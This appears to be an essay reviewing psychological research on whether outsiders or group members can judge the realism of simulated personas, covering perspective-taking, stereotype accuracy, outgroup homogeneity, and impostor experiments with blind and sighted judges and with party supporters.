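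The most consistent evidence that imagining another person's point of view improves accuracy concerns people who say they do it often. Israelashvili, Sauter and Fischer (2019), in *How Well Can We Assess Our Ability to Understand Others' Feelings?*, asked 1,347 Americans how often they try to see things from other people's point of view, then tested how well they recognised emotions in photographs and films. The correlation was 0.20, so the reported habit accounted for about 4% of the variation in accuracy. An earlier pooled analysis had found a correlation of only 0.10. People who pay close attention to others may both report the habit and recognise emotions well, in which case telling an inattentive rater to imagine someone else's point of view would do little to improve their accuracy.

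Much of the wider research cannot answer this question because the researchers never checked whether people's guesses were correct. The review *Perspective-Taking and Reactions Toward Poor Performers in Groups* states that intense perspective-taking helps people understand others' thoughts, but it also notes that researchers usually measure how intensely people do it rather than what they conclude.

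### Learning from feedback

Feedback is more promising, as Ickes's estimate of a 10% improvement suggested. Damen, van Amelsvoort and colleagues (2021), in *Lifting the curse of knowing*, compared two kinds of feedback, using stories like the one about the comedian. In one story, Tom sits through a dull dance class, then messages his friend Eileen that he "can't think of better ways to spend my Tuesday evenings". The 142 students rated how Eileen would take the message, from 1 (definitely sincere) to 7 (definitely sarcastic). The researchers counted 1 as the correct answer because Eileen didn't know the class had been dull.

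After each rating, one group learned how wrong the rating was. A second group read a continuation in which Eileen looks forward to joining the class, and a control group read a continuation that did not reveal what she thought of the message. All the students then rated the same message again. The second ratings averaged 3.84 in the control group, 1.80 in the group that had learned its error, and 1.58 in the group that had read Eileen's reaction. Private knowledge of Tom's experience stopped affecting the ratings only in this last group.

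The gains carried over to later stories only for the students who learned how wrong they were. But the correct answer was always 1, so they could have improved just by learning to choose low numbers. Eileen is also a fictional character, so the researchers had to decide what she thought.

Pointing out the gap in knowledge does not seem to be enough. Damen and colleagues describe an earlier experiment of theirs in which students had to state what Tom's friend knew and were told if they got it wrong. The students still expected the friend to hear sarcasm. Feedback does not always help either. In *Are you thinking what I'm thinking?*, Nedergaard and Smith (2024) had pairs of players give each other one-word clues to a hidden word, with feedback after every turn. A good clue for "heart" is "cardiovascular", since "love" would lead a partner to many other words. In the first of three experiments,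 players did not seem to get better at taking their partner's view.

### Asking instead of imagining

The students who read Eileen's reaction learned her view from the text instead of having to infer it. Eyal and colleagues call this perspective-getting, and they tested it in their last experiment, with 104 couples who had been together for ten years on average. As in Epley's test of married couples, one partner predicted the other's answers to 20 statements on a seven-point scale. Some predictors first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were living it, while others spent five minutes asking their partner about all or half of the statements.

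| What the predictor did | Exact hits out of 20 | Average miss in points | Hits they believed they had made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used any strategy (control) | 4.9 | 1.46 | 12.6 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 4.0 | 1.71 | 13.5 |
| Asked about half the statements (two groups) | 7.4 and 6.4 | 1.15 and 1.21 | 14.5 and 13.5 |
| Asked about all the statements | 8.6 | 0.88 | 14.8 |

The difference between the first two rows in how many predictions were exactly right could be due to chance, but the difference in how far off the predictions were was statistically clear. Asking partners for their opinions improved accuracy by a wide margin on every measure. Even so, people who had just heard their partner's opinions got fewer than half exactly right, because the partners didn't use the scale when they talked and the predictors had to convert what they heard into numbers.

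The improvement was limited to the statements the couple had discussed, partly because the researchers had chosen statements that were unrelated to one another. The limit still matters for raters, because someone who has talked to blind women about ovens will not necessarily be a better judge of a persona discussing public transport.

Later work has mostly supported the advantage of asking. Sabato, Gozlan and Eyal (2025), in *Adolescents' Preferred and Inferred Strategies for Being Accurately Understood by Their Parents*, report that it also holds for friends, strangers and ideological opponents. *The Benefits and Obstacles to Perspective Getting* (2021) describes three experiments, two of which found a benefit. In one, students guessed what another person would think various products cost. Those who could chat with the person first were off by 29 euros on average, compared with 37 for those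 who had no chance to ask. Asking did not help students predict how happy someone would be with a share of some money, probably because most people feel much the same about that, so the students' own reactions were a good enough guide.

### Do people know how accurate they are?

Judging by the last column of the table, confidence is a poor basis for deciding which ratings to keep. The predictors believed they had made 13.7 exact hits on average, but they had made 6.2. People who had asked their partner about every statement were nearly twice as accurate as the control group but hardly more confident.

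In the experiments with photographs and films of strangers, participants slightly underestimated their scores on most tests, but they greatly overestimated their scores when they had met the other person and had to predict opinions or preferences. Eyal and colleagues think familiarity made the task feel easier. The strict scoring probably also explains part of the overestimate, since even strangers who had only exchanged introductions expected 8 hits out of 21 and got between 3 and 4.

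A filter could still work if the more confident people were also the more accurate ones, even if all of them overrated themselves. They were, but only just. Over the experiments with partners and acquaintances, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was between 0.10 and 0.14, depending on the measure of accuracy. Suppose a researcher keeps the more confident half of a panel. If both qualities follow a bell curve, that half is about 0.8 standard deviations above average in confidence, so at the higher correlation its advantage in accuracy is

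$$0.8 \times 0.14 \approx 0.11 \text{ standard deviations}.$$

That would mean losing half the panel to gain about a third of a hit out of 20 in the experiment with the couples.

Confidence may also discourage people from asking others what they think. In the third experiment in *The Benefits and Obstacles to Perspective Getting*, friends could talk for five minutes before one predicted the other's opinions. Among those free to ask anything, 70% asked about some of the opinions but only 12.5% did so thoroughly, and more confident people were less likely to ask. Telling them that asking was the best strategy made no difference. A panel selected for confidence might therefore be the least inclined to check its impressions with a blind person.

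## How accurate are people's beliefs about groups they do not belong to?

The sighted colleague who imagined being a blind woman relied on the belief that blind people cannot manage touchscreens, and any outsider who rates a persona relies on similar beliefs about the persona's group. Psychologists call such beliefs stereotypes, and many use the word without implying that the belief is false or hostile. Stereotype accuracy is how closely these beliefs match measured facts about the group.

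### Right order, wrong numbers

Suppose the designer asks two sighted colleagues how common five characteristics are among blind people. All the figures here are invented.

| Characteristic | True share | Colleague A's belief | Colleague B's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a guide dog | 5% | 15% | 25% |
| Reads braille every day | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Blind from birth | 15% | 45% | 15% |
| Carries a white cane | 20% | 60% | 10% |
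| Sees nothing at all | 25% | 75% | 5% |
| **Correlation with the truth** | | 1 | −1 |
| **Average error** | | 30 points | 12 points |

Colleague A's estimates are all three times too high, so they rise exactly in step with the true shares and the correlation is perfect. The average error is nevertheless

$$\frac{10 + 20 + 30 + 40 + 50}{5} = 30 \text{ percentage points}.$$

Colleague B ranks the five characteristics in exactly the wrong order, but B's estimates are much closer to the true figures on average. Which colleague would be the better rater depends on the task. A knows that seeing nothing at all is more common than having a guide dog, and B believes the opposite. But if the designer generated 20 personas and 15 of them saw nothing at all, when the accurate number would be five, A would find that normal and B would object.

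A's errors could also have two different causes. A may have an exaggerated picture of blindness, or may give high numbers for everything. To tell these apart, a researcher has to ask about characteristics that go against the common picture, such as using a smartphone every day. Say 70% of blind people do this. If A guesses 40%, A underestimates this characteristic by 30 points while overestimating what fits the picture by 30, which is exaggeration. If A guesses 100%, A overestimates both by 30 points, which is a tendency to give high numbers.

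In *Definition and Assessment of Accuracy in Social Stereotypes*, Judd and Park (1993) distinguish three ways of misjudging a group. Stereotypic inaccuracy is exaggerating how well the group fits its stereotype, valence inaccuracy is seeing the group as better or worse than it is, and dispersion inaccuracy is misjudging how much its members differ. To measure all three, Judd and Park recommend having members of two groups judge both groups on flattering and unflattering attributes, including some of each that fit the stereotype and some that don't. Few studies do all of this, and many disagreements about stereotype accuracy arise because researchers measure different things.

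### Lee Jussim's case for accuracy

Lee Jussim, a social psychologist at Rutgers University, argues that stereotypes are much more accurate than his colleagues have assumed. In *Unasked Questions* (2018), he writes that for about 70 years psychologists hardly tested whether stereotypes are inaccurate, and that many defined them as inaccurate. In *Stereotype Accuracy is One of the Largest and Most Replicable Effects*, an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, he replies that researchers who accept this definition must prove a belief false before calling it a stereotype. Since they have rarely done so, he argues, there would be few known stereotypes.

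In a 2009 review, Jussim and his colleagues counted a belief about a percentage as accurate if it fell within 10 points of the true figure, and as a near miss if it fell within 20. For correlations, their threshold for accuracy was 0.40. Colleague A meets the percentage standard only for guide dogs, but has the highest possible correlation.

Jussim counts over 50 studies that have tested the accuracy of stereotypes. The best results concern demographic groups and facts that governments record. In 1978, Clark McCauley and Christopher Stitt asked several groups of Americans about matters such as Black Americans' rates of high school completion and unemployment, and compared the answers with official statistics. The respondents tended to understate the real differences. People around the world also believe that women are warmer and men more assertive, and personality questionnaires show small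 differences in the same directions. *Précis of Social Perception and Social Reality* (2015), a summary of Jussim's book, concludes that people's perceptions of groups are at least moderately accurate and often highly so.

Jussim points out that stereotype accuracy often reaches a correlation of 0.50, a level that fewer than 5% of the effects in social psychology exceed. This comparison makes stereotypes look somewhat more accurate than they are, because many of the highest correlations use the average belief of a whole sample, which usually matches the facts better than a single rater's beliefs do.

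Critics have challenged the criterion used to judge accuracy, the choice of attributes and what accuracy is supposed to justify. Researchers often check beliefs about a group's personality traits against its members' self-reports, which the same stereotypes may influence. Jussim accepts that every criterion has weaknesses, including self-reports, expert judgement and observed behaviour, but thinks it is inconsistent for psychologists to reject them all and still claim to know that ordinary people are wrong.

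The objection about attributes is harder to answer because people may not think in percentages, even though percentages are convenient to check. In a 2017 commentary on Jussim's book, Lin Bian and Andrei Cimpian argued that most stereotypes are general statements such as "ducks lay eggs", which people accept even though only adult female ducks lay them. Someone may firmly believe that blind people read braille and still give a sensible estimate when asked how many do. It is unclear whether a rater judging a braille-reading persona uses the general belief or the estimate.

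People who correctly believe that two groups differ can still be wrong about the cause. A rater may know that blind people are less likely to have a job, but attribute this to limits on what blind people can do and overlook employers who won't hire them or software they can't use. This matters more for personas than for surveys because a persona often gives reasons for its circumstances. If a simulated blind woman says she gave up work because she could no longer cope, the rater's correct belief about employment may make a false explanation sound plausible.

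### Beliefs about national character

Jussim concedes that some stereotypes are inaccurate, and beliefs about nations are the best-known example. In *National Character Does Not Reflect Mean Personality Trait Levels in 49 Cultures*, Terracciano, Abdel-Khalek and colleagues (2005) asked 3,989 people, mostly students, to describe the typical member of their own culture on 30 scales, such as one from anxious to calm. The researchers then compared these descriptions with personality questionnaires that about 25,700 people had completed about themselves and another 11,500 or so had completed about somebody they knew.

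If the beliefs were accurate, cultures whose members describe the typical person as anxious would also have higher average anxiety scores. Across the traits, the median correlation between these descriptions and the average scores was 0.04, which is close to zero. People also exaggerated the differences between cultures. On a scale where 10 points is one standard deviation, Swiss Germans rated their typical compatriot 28 points more conscientious than Indonesians rated theirs. The largest difference between any two cultures in the ratings of real individuals was 8 points. Canadians and Americans had similar personality profiles on the questionnaires, but their descriptions of their own typical citizen tended to be opposites.

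All of these people belonged to the group they described, so membership did not give them an accurate idea of its average personality. Two people from the same culture agreed only weakly (0.17), but the average of about 81 people's answers was very stable (0.94), so another 81 people from that culture would have produced nearly the same average. Most of the error in that average was therefore shared rather than random.

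Experience of a culture did not seem to help much either. Terracciano and colleagues cite an earlier test in which experts in cross-cultural psychology judged 26 cultures and did no better than chance. In another test, people who had lived in both the United States and the Philippines compared the typical American with the typical Filipino. They largely agreed with one another, but their comparisons did not match the differences between Americans' and Filipinos' descriptions of themselves. The people who had lived in both countries are the nearest equivalent in this research to immersed outsiders such as the mobility instructor.

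When beliefs about national character disagree with personality questionnaires, the questionnaires may be at fault. In *What Do Cross-National Comparisons of Personality Traits Tell Us?* (2008), Steven Heine and colleagues argued that people rate themselves against those around them. A fairly punctual person in a very punctual country may tick "not very punctual". If everyone does this, national averages will hide real differences. Heine and colleagues therefore looked at outward signs of conscientiousness, such as the accuracy of a country's public clocks. These signs correlated strongly with beliefs about national character but not with people's ratings of themselves or of others they knew.

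Differences in how people use rating scales may add to the problem. Some populations choose the ends of a scale more readily than others, and *The Effect of Response Style on Self Reported Conscientiousness across 20 Countries* suggests that this partly explains the odd ranking of countries on that trait. Terracciano and colleagues anticipated the objection that people rate themselves by comparison with their neighbours. They replied that questionnaire averages differ between cultures in consistent ways and that self-ratings agree with ratings by others. But others who live in the same country probably use the same local standard, so their agreement does not rule out the objection.

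Heine's evidence covers only conscientiousness, one of the five broad traits in the study, and does not explain the failure on the other four. But it shows that a belief can look worthless by one criterion and well founded by another. A designer who compares the oven personas with blind women's self-ratings of confidence in the kitchen could have the same problem, because a blind woman may rate herself against other blind women or against her sighted sister.

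### What Americans believe about Democrats and Republicans

A party's makeup is easier to measure than a nation's personality. In *The Parties in our Heads*, Ahler and Sood (2017) asked 1,000 Americans what percentage of each party's supporters belonged to each of four groups that people associate with that party. They took the true percentages from large surveys.

| Group | True share | Own party's estimate | Other party's estimate |
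|---|---|---|---|
| **Democrats who are** | | | |
| Black | 24% | 39% | 46% |
| Union members | 11% | 37% | 44% |
| Gay, lesbian or bisexual | 6% | 29% | 38% |
| Atheist or agnostic | 9% | 25% | 36% |
| **Republicans who are** | | | |
| Earning over $250,000 | 2% | 33% | 44% |
| Evangelical | 34% | 43% | 44% |
| Southern | 36% | 40% | 44% |
| 65 or older | 21% | 38% | 44% |

On average, respondents overestimated these shares by 342%. That average is high largely because of the share of Republicans who are rich, which is so small that any sizeable error is very large in relative terms. Without that group, the average falls to about 157%. People's estimates were about 18 percentage points too high for their own party and 25 for the other, so belonging to a party reduced the error by less than a third.

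The estimates again meet one of Jussim's two standards and mostly miss the other. Across the eight groups, the average estimates correlate with the true shares at about 0.64, above his threshold of 0.40. But only the estimates for evangelicals and Southerners fall within 10 points of the truth. Three more are near misses, and three are plainly wrong. A rater with these beliefs would know that evangelical Republicans are more common than rich ones, but would see nothing strange in a simulated Republican electorate where a third of people earn over $250,000.

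Respondents might have given answers they didn't believe in order to express hostility. For example, a Democrat who dislikes both Republicans and the rich might overstate the share of Republicans who are rich. Ahler and Sood tested this by offering some people five cents for every answer within five points of the truth, enough to nearly triple their pay for the survey. Their answers were no more accurate than those of people who weren't offered the money. Each condition had fewer than 100 people, so the test could have missed a small effect, but hostility also doesn't explain why people were so wrong about their own party.

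Hedging is a more serious alternative. People who are unsure of a percentage may move their answer towards the middle of the scale. Someone who knew all eight true shares but always answered halfway between the truth and 50% would give an average answer of 34%. That is close to the respondents' average of 38%, even though this person would have no false beliefs about either party.

Another part of Ahler and Sood's experiment shows that hedging can't be the whole story. They made some participants divide a party into categories that had to add up to 100%. Those who judged Republicans put 29% of them above $250,000 a year and only 19% below $50,000. The true figures were 2% and 41%. Hedging can shrink a difference, but it cannot reverse one. The participants also underestimated how many Democrats were white or Protestant and how many Republicans were under 40, which is the pattern that Judd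 and Park's test for exaggeration looks for. (People often overestimate traits that distinguish a group, even when most of its members lack them.)

People who followed political news most closely had the most distorted beliefs for seven of the eight groups. Ahler and Sood suspect that the media are partly responsible, since few people meet a representative sample of a party's supporters, though their data show only a correlation. If they are right, someone who has seen many films and charity appeals about blind people may be a worse judge of a blind persona than someone who has seen none.

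### Are people more wrong about other groups than about their own?

People also misjudge others on subjects besides American political parties. Bursztyn and Yang (2022), in *Misperceptions About Others*, reviewed 81 papers that measured 434 beliefs about other people's characteristics, opinions and behaviour, from the number of immigrants in a country to neighbours' vaccinations. They counted an answer as correct if it fell within half a standard deviation of the truth. By that standard, only about a fifth of the beliefs were correct for a majority of respondents.

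Respondents also tended to err in the same direction. In the United States, more than 11 people overestimated the share of immigrants for every one who underestimated it, and in Europe the ratio was about three to one. Careless or random answers would have fallen more evenly above and below the true share.

Few studies ask both groups the same question, which is necessary for a fair comparison between people's beliefs about their own group and their beliefs about another. Bursztyn and Yang found eight papers that did. For more than half of the beliefs, people were correct about their own group more often than about the other group. Their answers about their own group also varied less and were less lopsided. But five of the eight papers were about Democrats and Republicans, who have reasons to misjudge each other that sighted and blind people do not.

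Some evidence from outside politics suggests the same. *Why Accuracy Dominates Bias and Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, a summary of Jussim's work, describes a 1996 study by Carey Ryan of Black and white American students' beliefs about each other. Both groups were very accurate, though each was more accurate about itself than about the other. The Black students' beliefs about white students were the most biased, so a minority's familiarity with the majority does not guarantee that its beliefs about the majority are unbiased.

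Bursztyn and Yang also compared people's own views with the views they attributed to others. People tended to think that members of their own group agreed with them and that members of other groups held opposite views. This complicates the finding from mind-reading research that people project their own views onto others. A sighted colleague who loves the touchscreen may assume that blind women would dislike it. But most of this evidence is again about politics, where opponents do disagree about many things, so some of the perceived contrast was probably correct.

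Bursztyn and Yang's review may exaggerate how often people are wrong. They included any paper that measured beliefs about others, whether or not it was about errors, but they accept that researchers and journals may favour topics on which people turn out to be mistaken. Ahler and Sood likewise chose groups that people already associated with each party, so their results are weak evidence about beliefs on less stereotyped matters, such as how many Democrats own a dog. Heterodox Academy, an organisation that promotes open debate in universities, notes in a review of similar political studies that some had small or unrepresentative samples and others had debatable question wording.

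Another possible problem is that these studies usually treat what people say about their own opinions as the truth. People may hide a stigmatized view when asked about themselves but report it honestly when asked about others. Bursztyn and Yang point out that an apparent misperception could then be more accurate than the self-reports. Where researchers have checked, this has mostly not been a major problem.

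Paying people for correct answers made no consistent difference across the reviewed studies, which supports Ahler and Sood's conclusion that people believe the answers they give. Giving people the correct figures helped more. In about 40% of the studies that did this and measured the result against the truth, beliefs moved at least halfway towards it. A designer could therefore give raters some basic statistics about blindness before they start, although statistics on guide dogs will not help them judge what blind women think of an oven.

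### When a stereotype improves a guess

Even a rough picture of a group can be useful to someone who knows nothing else about a person. Epley told the University of Chicago Magazine that stereotypes help raise people's accuracy about others above chance. Karyn Lewis and colleagues measured this effect in *Reading Between the Minds* by having 161 students guess the thoughts of filmed new mothers.

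Separate coders rated each real thought and each guess from 1 to 4 for how typical it was of new mothers. One thought, about how exhausting a newborn is, scored 3.71. Another, about a mother's sadness, "as if the pre-baby me has been lost", scored 1.71. The table shows the accuracy, out of 100, that the researchers' statistical model predicts for thoughts and guesses one standard deviation above or below average in typicality.

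| | Untypical thought | Typical thought |
|---|---|---|
| Untypical guess | 21 | 18 |
| Stereotypical guess | 25 | 35 |

When a mother's thought was typical, a stereotypical guess nearly doubled the score, an advantage of about 16 points. The advantage shrank to about 4 points when her thought was unusual. The pattern remained after the researchers allowed for how easy each thought was to infer from the film.

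The students' accuracy seems to have come mostly from such general knowledge of what new mothers think. Their guesses averaged 24 out of 100. To see how much of this reflected insight into particular moments, the researchers also scored the guesses against the wrong thoughts. The guesses averaged 20 when scored against a different thought from the same mother, and 17 when scored against a thought from a different mother.

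New motherhood is a favourable case for judging by stereotype, because most people know some mothers and Lewis and colleagues describe the stereotype as mostly neutral or positive. They expect a largely false stereotype to lower accuracy, but did not test one. Stereotypical guesses were also more accurate in Hodges and Kezer's study of Middle Eastern men. Hodges and Kezer suggest that the students' stereotypes may have helped because they were less negative than expected. In the study by Lewis and colleagues, coders judged what a typical new mother would say, but the study tested that stereotype only against the mothers in the films, not against new mothers in general.

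A rater who knows the stereotype will probably rate a simulated mother who complains of exhaustion as realistic, and many real mothers would agree. The same rater may rate one who mourns her former self as less realistic, although a real mother in the study reported that thought.

### Why flattened portrayals can look normal

People also tend to believe that members of other groups are more alike than members of their own. Psychologists call this the outgroup homogeneity effect. It includes both the belief that most members of the other group fit its stereotype and the belief that they cluster closely around their group's average, whatever that average is. Researchers have used at least 11 measures of perceived variety. *Measuring the Measures*, by Boldry, Gaertner and Quinn, compared them by pooling results from 12,078 participants.

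Someone who sees another group as less varied than their own may be right, since some groups are less varied. *Accuracy in the Judgment of In-Group and Out-Group Variability* (1991), by Charles Judd, Carey Ryan and Bernadette Park, compared people's beliefs about the variety within groups with how much random samples of members differed in their descriptions of themselves. Participants overestimated how far members of the other group fitted its stereotype. They were also less sensitive to real differences in variety when they judged the other group, particularly differences in how many members fitted the stereotype.

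Insiders do not always see more variety in their own group than in other groups. In 1987, Bernd Simon and Rupert Brown found that people in a numerical minority saw members of their own group as more alike than members of the majority. Blind raters might therefore also underestimate how much blind people differ, especially if they think of blind people as a small group with shared interests.

An outsider who expects little variety in a group will have trouble noticing when a language model produces too little. The four invented blind women rated the oven 1, 2, 4 and 5. If the designer's colleagues believed that almost all blind women would rate it between 2 and 4, they would see nothing wrong with a simulation in which everyone gives it 3. If four personas instead reproduced the real women's answers, the colleagues would probably find Ana's 1 and Dora's 5 unrealistic.

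If the designer keeps only the personas that the colleagues find realistic, Beth and Carla remain. The average rating is still 3, so checking it would not reveal a problem. But the designer would no longer hear from the woman who would never buy the oven or the one who would buy it at once.

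## Do members of a group detect impostors better than outsiders do?

A rater who is blind might have told the designer that Ana's 1 and Dora's 5 were ordinary answers. Many thinkers have held that members of a group know things about it that outsiders cannot. Standpoint theory, which feminist philosophers such as Nancy Hartsock and Sandra Harding developed in the 1970s and 1980s, offers a reason. People with little power have to understand the powerful to get by, while the powerful can manage without understanding them. On this view, a blind woman knows a good deal about how sighted people think and what they overlook. Most standpoint theorists add that such insight takes reflection and does not come automatically with membership.

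In *Insiders and Outsiders* (1972), the American sociologist Robert Merton had already examined a stronger claim that some advocates of a "black social science" were making at the time. This claim, which Merton called the Insider doctrine, is that members of a group have privileged access to knowledge about it and outsiders cannot gain that knowledge. The opposing Outsider doctrine holds that only a detached observer sees a group clearly. Merton rejected both because they define people by a single group, when everyone belongs to many. A 20-year-old who has been blind from birth shares the simulated woman's blindness but not her age or her memory of seeing, while a sighted widow of 58 who also lives alone may know more about cooking for one. An insider can therefore miss how much members differ, and an outsider who feels detached still sees the group as a member of other groups. Merton concluded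 that knowledge of society grows through exchange between insiders and outsiders.

Experiments can test whether insiders judge portrayals of their group more accurately than outsiders do, which is a separate question from whether insiders have a right to judge them. The earlier evidence was discouraging because new mothers were no better at reading other new mothers' thoughts, and people misjudged their own national character. But those studies tested judgments of individual thoughts or group averages. In an impostor test, judges try to distinguish what group members wrote or said from the words of people pretending to be members. The criterion is unusually clear because the researchers know who produced each text.

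### Separating skill from trust

A judge who calls most texts genuine will be right about most of the genuine ones without having any skill. Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics that psychologists borrowed from radar research, separates the judge's skill from this general leaning. Let $H$ be the share of genuine texts that a judge calls genuine, and $F$ the share of fakes that the same judge calls genuine. The judge's sensitivity is

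$$d' = z(H) - z(F),$$

where $z$ turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that $z(0.5) = 0$ and $z(0.84)$ is about 1. A judge who accepts fakes as often as genuine texts has a $d'$ of zero, which is chance. The judge's response bias is

$$\text{leaning} = \frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2},$$

which is positive for a trusting judge and negative for a suspicious one. (Researchers usually call this quantity $c$ and disagree about which direction should be positive, so the results below give the direction in words.)

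Suppose a judge calls 80% of genuine texts and 70% of fakes genuine. Then

$$d' = z(0.80) - z(0.70) = 0.84 - 0.52 = 0.32,$$

which is poor, and the leaning is 0.68 towards "genuine". A suspicious judge who accepts only 40% of the genuine texts and 28% of the fakes has almost exactly the same $d'$. The two judges would give a set of personas very different scores for realism, although neither is better than the other at recognising a real person.

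The calculation requires both shares. A researcher who shows raters only simulated personas learns $F$ but not $H$. If the designer's colleagues accept 70% of the simulated women as realistic, the personas may be good, or the colleagues may accept nearly everything.

### Learning to talk like a member

Harry Collins and Robert Evans, sociologists at Cardiff University, have used impostor tests since the early 2000s to study what outsiders can learn about a group. Their Imitation Game adapts the parlour game on which Alan Turing based his test for computers. A judge from the target group exchanges typed messages with two hidden players, one who belongs to the group and one who pretends to. The judge makes up the questions and decides from the answers which player is the impostor. According to Cardiff University's *Masquerade* (2013), blind players passed as sighted about 80% of the time, but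 sighted players passed as blind only about 15% of the time.

Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, explain the difference by separating what a group does from how it talks. Someone with contributory expertise can do what members do. Someone with interactional expertise can't, but has learned to talk about it as members do through long conversation with them. One of their examples is Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks, who had been almost totally disabled from birth but spoke fluently about a world in which she could do very little. Blind people learn how sighted people talk by spending their lives in conversation with them, while few sighted people spend much time listening to blind people.

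The strongest form of the theory predicts that an outsider who has talked with members enough will be indistinguishable from them in any test that uses only language. *Experiments with interactional expertise* (Collins, Evans and colleagues, 2006) describes the first experiments, which involved colour-blind people and people with perfect pitch. Collins later told Scientific American's *Scientists Know Better Than You* that people who could see colour had been unable to pick out the colour-blind players by questioning them. Collins also passed as a gravitational-wave physicist after years of fieldwork with physicists in that field. The rules of that test were generous. It excluded mathematics and personal questions, the researchers edited out signs of style, and the judges had to concentrate on the substance of the answers. *An Imitation Game concerning gravitational wave physics* reports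 a more elaborate test with eight technical questions, in which Collins's marks compared well with those of specialists.

If this is right, whether an insider can detect an impostor depends heavily on how much of the group's talk the impostor has absorbed. A language model is an extreme case because it has learned from an enormous amount of text but has no practical experience, such as crossing a street or using an oven. In the 1990s, Collins argued that computers could not acquire this kind of understanding because they could not be raised in a society.

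The 80% and 15% figures measure how well people pretend. They do not show that insiders judge better than outsiders, because no outsider judged the same players. Blind judges questioned blind players and sighted impostors, while sighted judges questioned sighted players and blind impostors. The sighted impostors may have been so unconvincing that outsiders would have caught them too. The 80% is also hard to interpret. A judge who has to choose between two players would pick a flawless impostor half the time, so at 80%, either the blind impostors seemed more sighted than the sighted players, or the researchers counted some games as passes even though the judge did not guess wrong.

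In the late 1980s, Collins tested whether women were better than men at spotting men who posed as women, and they did not seem to be. Collins and Evans suggest that any difference would be small, because men and women know each other well enough to imitate each other, and that the early version of the test was too crude to measure it. With a later version, judges of both sexes identified the impostors more often than chance would explain.

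### Crossing a street

Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021), in *The Modified Imitation Game*, had insiders and outsiders judge the same texts. The texts came from eight blind and eight sighted people, who imagined walking up to a junction with traffic lights and described aloud how they would cross. Each person did this twice, once honestly and once pretending to belong to the other group. Seven of the blind speakers had been blind from birth and one since age three. The researchers transcribed the 32 accounts and removed fillers and repetitions.

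One blind speaker described walking along the inside of a rounded kerb, using the point where it straightens to line up with a guide dog, feeling around for a button that is rarely in the same place, and waving a hand forward before stepping out to warn drivers who might turn right. A sighted speaker pretending to be blind described listening for the direction of the traffic, waiting for the beeping signal and feeling for the lines of the crossing with a cane. These details are all plausible, but the sighted speaker says little about how a blind person finds the crossing and walks straight across it.

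Three groups of judges then read or listened to the accounts one at a time and decided whether each was genuine. The judges were 46 blind people, 39 sighted mobility specialists (who teach blind people to get around safely), and 136 other sighted people who said they did not often socialise with blind people. The specialists had master's degrees in the field and an average of 13 years' experience, which makes them immersed outsiders. The table gives each group's sensitivity. The two columns of percentages, which are not in the paper, are calculated from the estimates in its statistical model for a typical judge and a typical account.

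| Judges | $d'$, accounts of crossing blind | Genuine ones accepted | Imitations accepted | $d'$, accounts of crossing sighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind (46) | 0.94 | 83% | 50% | 0.24 |
| Mobility specialists (39) | 0.68 | 72% | 46% | 0.40 |
| Other sighted (136) | 0.44 | 69% | 52% | 0.67 |

Blind judges were clearly better than sighted judges at telling blind speakers from sighted impostors, with a $d'$ of 0.94 compared with 0.44. For judges with no bias toward either answer, these scores correspond to judging about 68% and 59% of the accounts correctly. Blind judges would therefore still be wrong about roughly one account in three.

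All three groups leaned towards answering "genuine", the blind judges most of all. As a result, the blind judges accepted about half of the imitations, much the same as the others did. Their advantage was in recognising other blind people. A stricter blind judge with the same sensitivity would catch more impostors but also reject more real blind people. This matters for personas because every persona is an imitation. If a designer replaces sighted raters with blind ones without also asking them to be suspicious, the new raters might accept about as many bad personas as before.

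The data do not establish Arsal and colleagues' conclusion that the specialists' insight into blind people's knowledge "appears not to be superior" to that of other sighted people. The specialists' $d'$ was about halfway between those of the other two groups. It was 0.24 higher than that of the other sighted judges, a difference that was not statistically significant ($p = 0.076$), and the reported test implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.03 to 0.50. The blind judges' advantage over the other sighted judges was 0.50, so years of professional contact with blind people could have given the specialists anywhere from none to nearly all of that advantage.

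The groups also differed in ways unrelated to blindness. The blind judges were 56 years old on average and received $25 each. The other sighted judges were 21 on average and took part for academic credit, so they may have known less about life or made less effort. But those explanations are unlikely, because each group was better at recognising its own members. As the last column of the table shows, when the task was to tell sighted speakers from blind people pretending to see, the same young judges had a $d'$ of 0.67, while the blind judges were not reliably better than chance.

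This result also went against expectations. Because the Cardiff players had so often passed as sighted, Arsal and colleagues had predicted that nobody would spot the blind impostors. They suggest that a lifetime of conversation with sighted people may not make up for never having seen. Philosophers who follow Hubert Dreyfus hold that people understand an activity only if their bodies can carry it out, and the result fits their view better than Collins's.

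Judges also gave a reason for each decision, and the researchers counted certain types of words in the reasons for correct decisions. When blind judges correctly accepted a blind speaker, they used more words expressing comparison and certainty than sighted judges did. The researchers take this as a sign that blind judges compared the account with their own experience. Such projection made people worse at reading individual strangers, but it may have helped here because blind people's ways of crossing a street have much in common. However, the researchers left out the reasons for wrong decisions, so we can't tell whether judges who made such comparisons were right more often.

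Eight speakers is a small sample of blind people, and all of them had lost their sight by the age of three. Someone who went blind at 45 might describe a crossing differently, and the blind judges might have mistaken that person for an impostor.

### Fake Democrats and fake Republicans

In an experiment on American party supporters, members of a party detected impostors no better than outsiders did. Adam Mastroianni, Jason Dana and Kris Nichols describe it in *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*, published in Experimental History. The economist Bryan Caplan coined that term for the challenge of passing as someone from the other side. In 2019, the researchers had 902 Democrats and Republicans write at least 100 words beginning "I'm a Republican because…" or "I'm a Democrat because…". They assigned the prompts at random, so about half of the writers had to pretend.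 Writers earned a bonus if they convinced most of their readers.

Another 746 party supporters each read 16 of these statements, a mix of real and fake ones from both parties, and could earn up to $4 by judging them correctly. They did no better than chance. Neither Democrats nor Republicans could tell real supporters of their own party from opponents posing as them, and readers were no better at judging statements from their own side than statements from the other side.

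Readers of both parties called too many statements real, which contributed to the result. Democrats were more suspicious of statements that claimed to come from Republicans, but they suspected real and fake ones equally, so their suspicion didn't make them more accurate. Confidence was unrelated to accuracy. People felt surer when they thought a statement was real, even if it was fake. Strong partisans judged as badly as moderates, and having friends or neighbours from the other party made little or no difference to accuracy.

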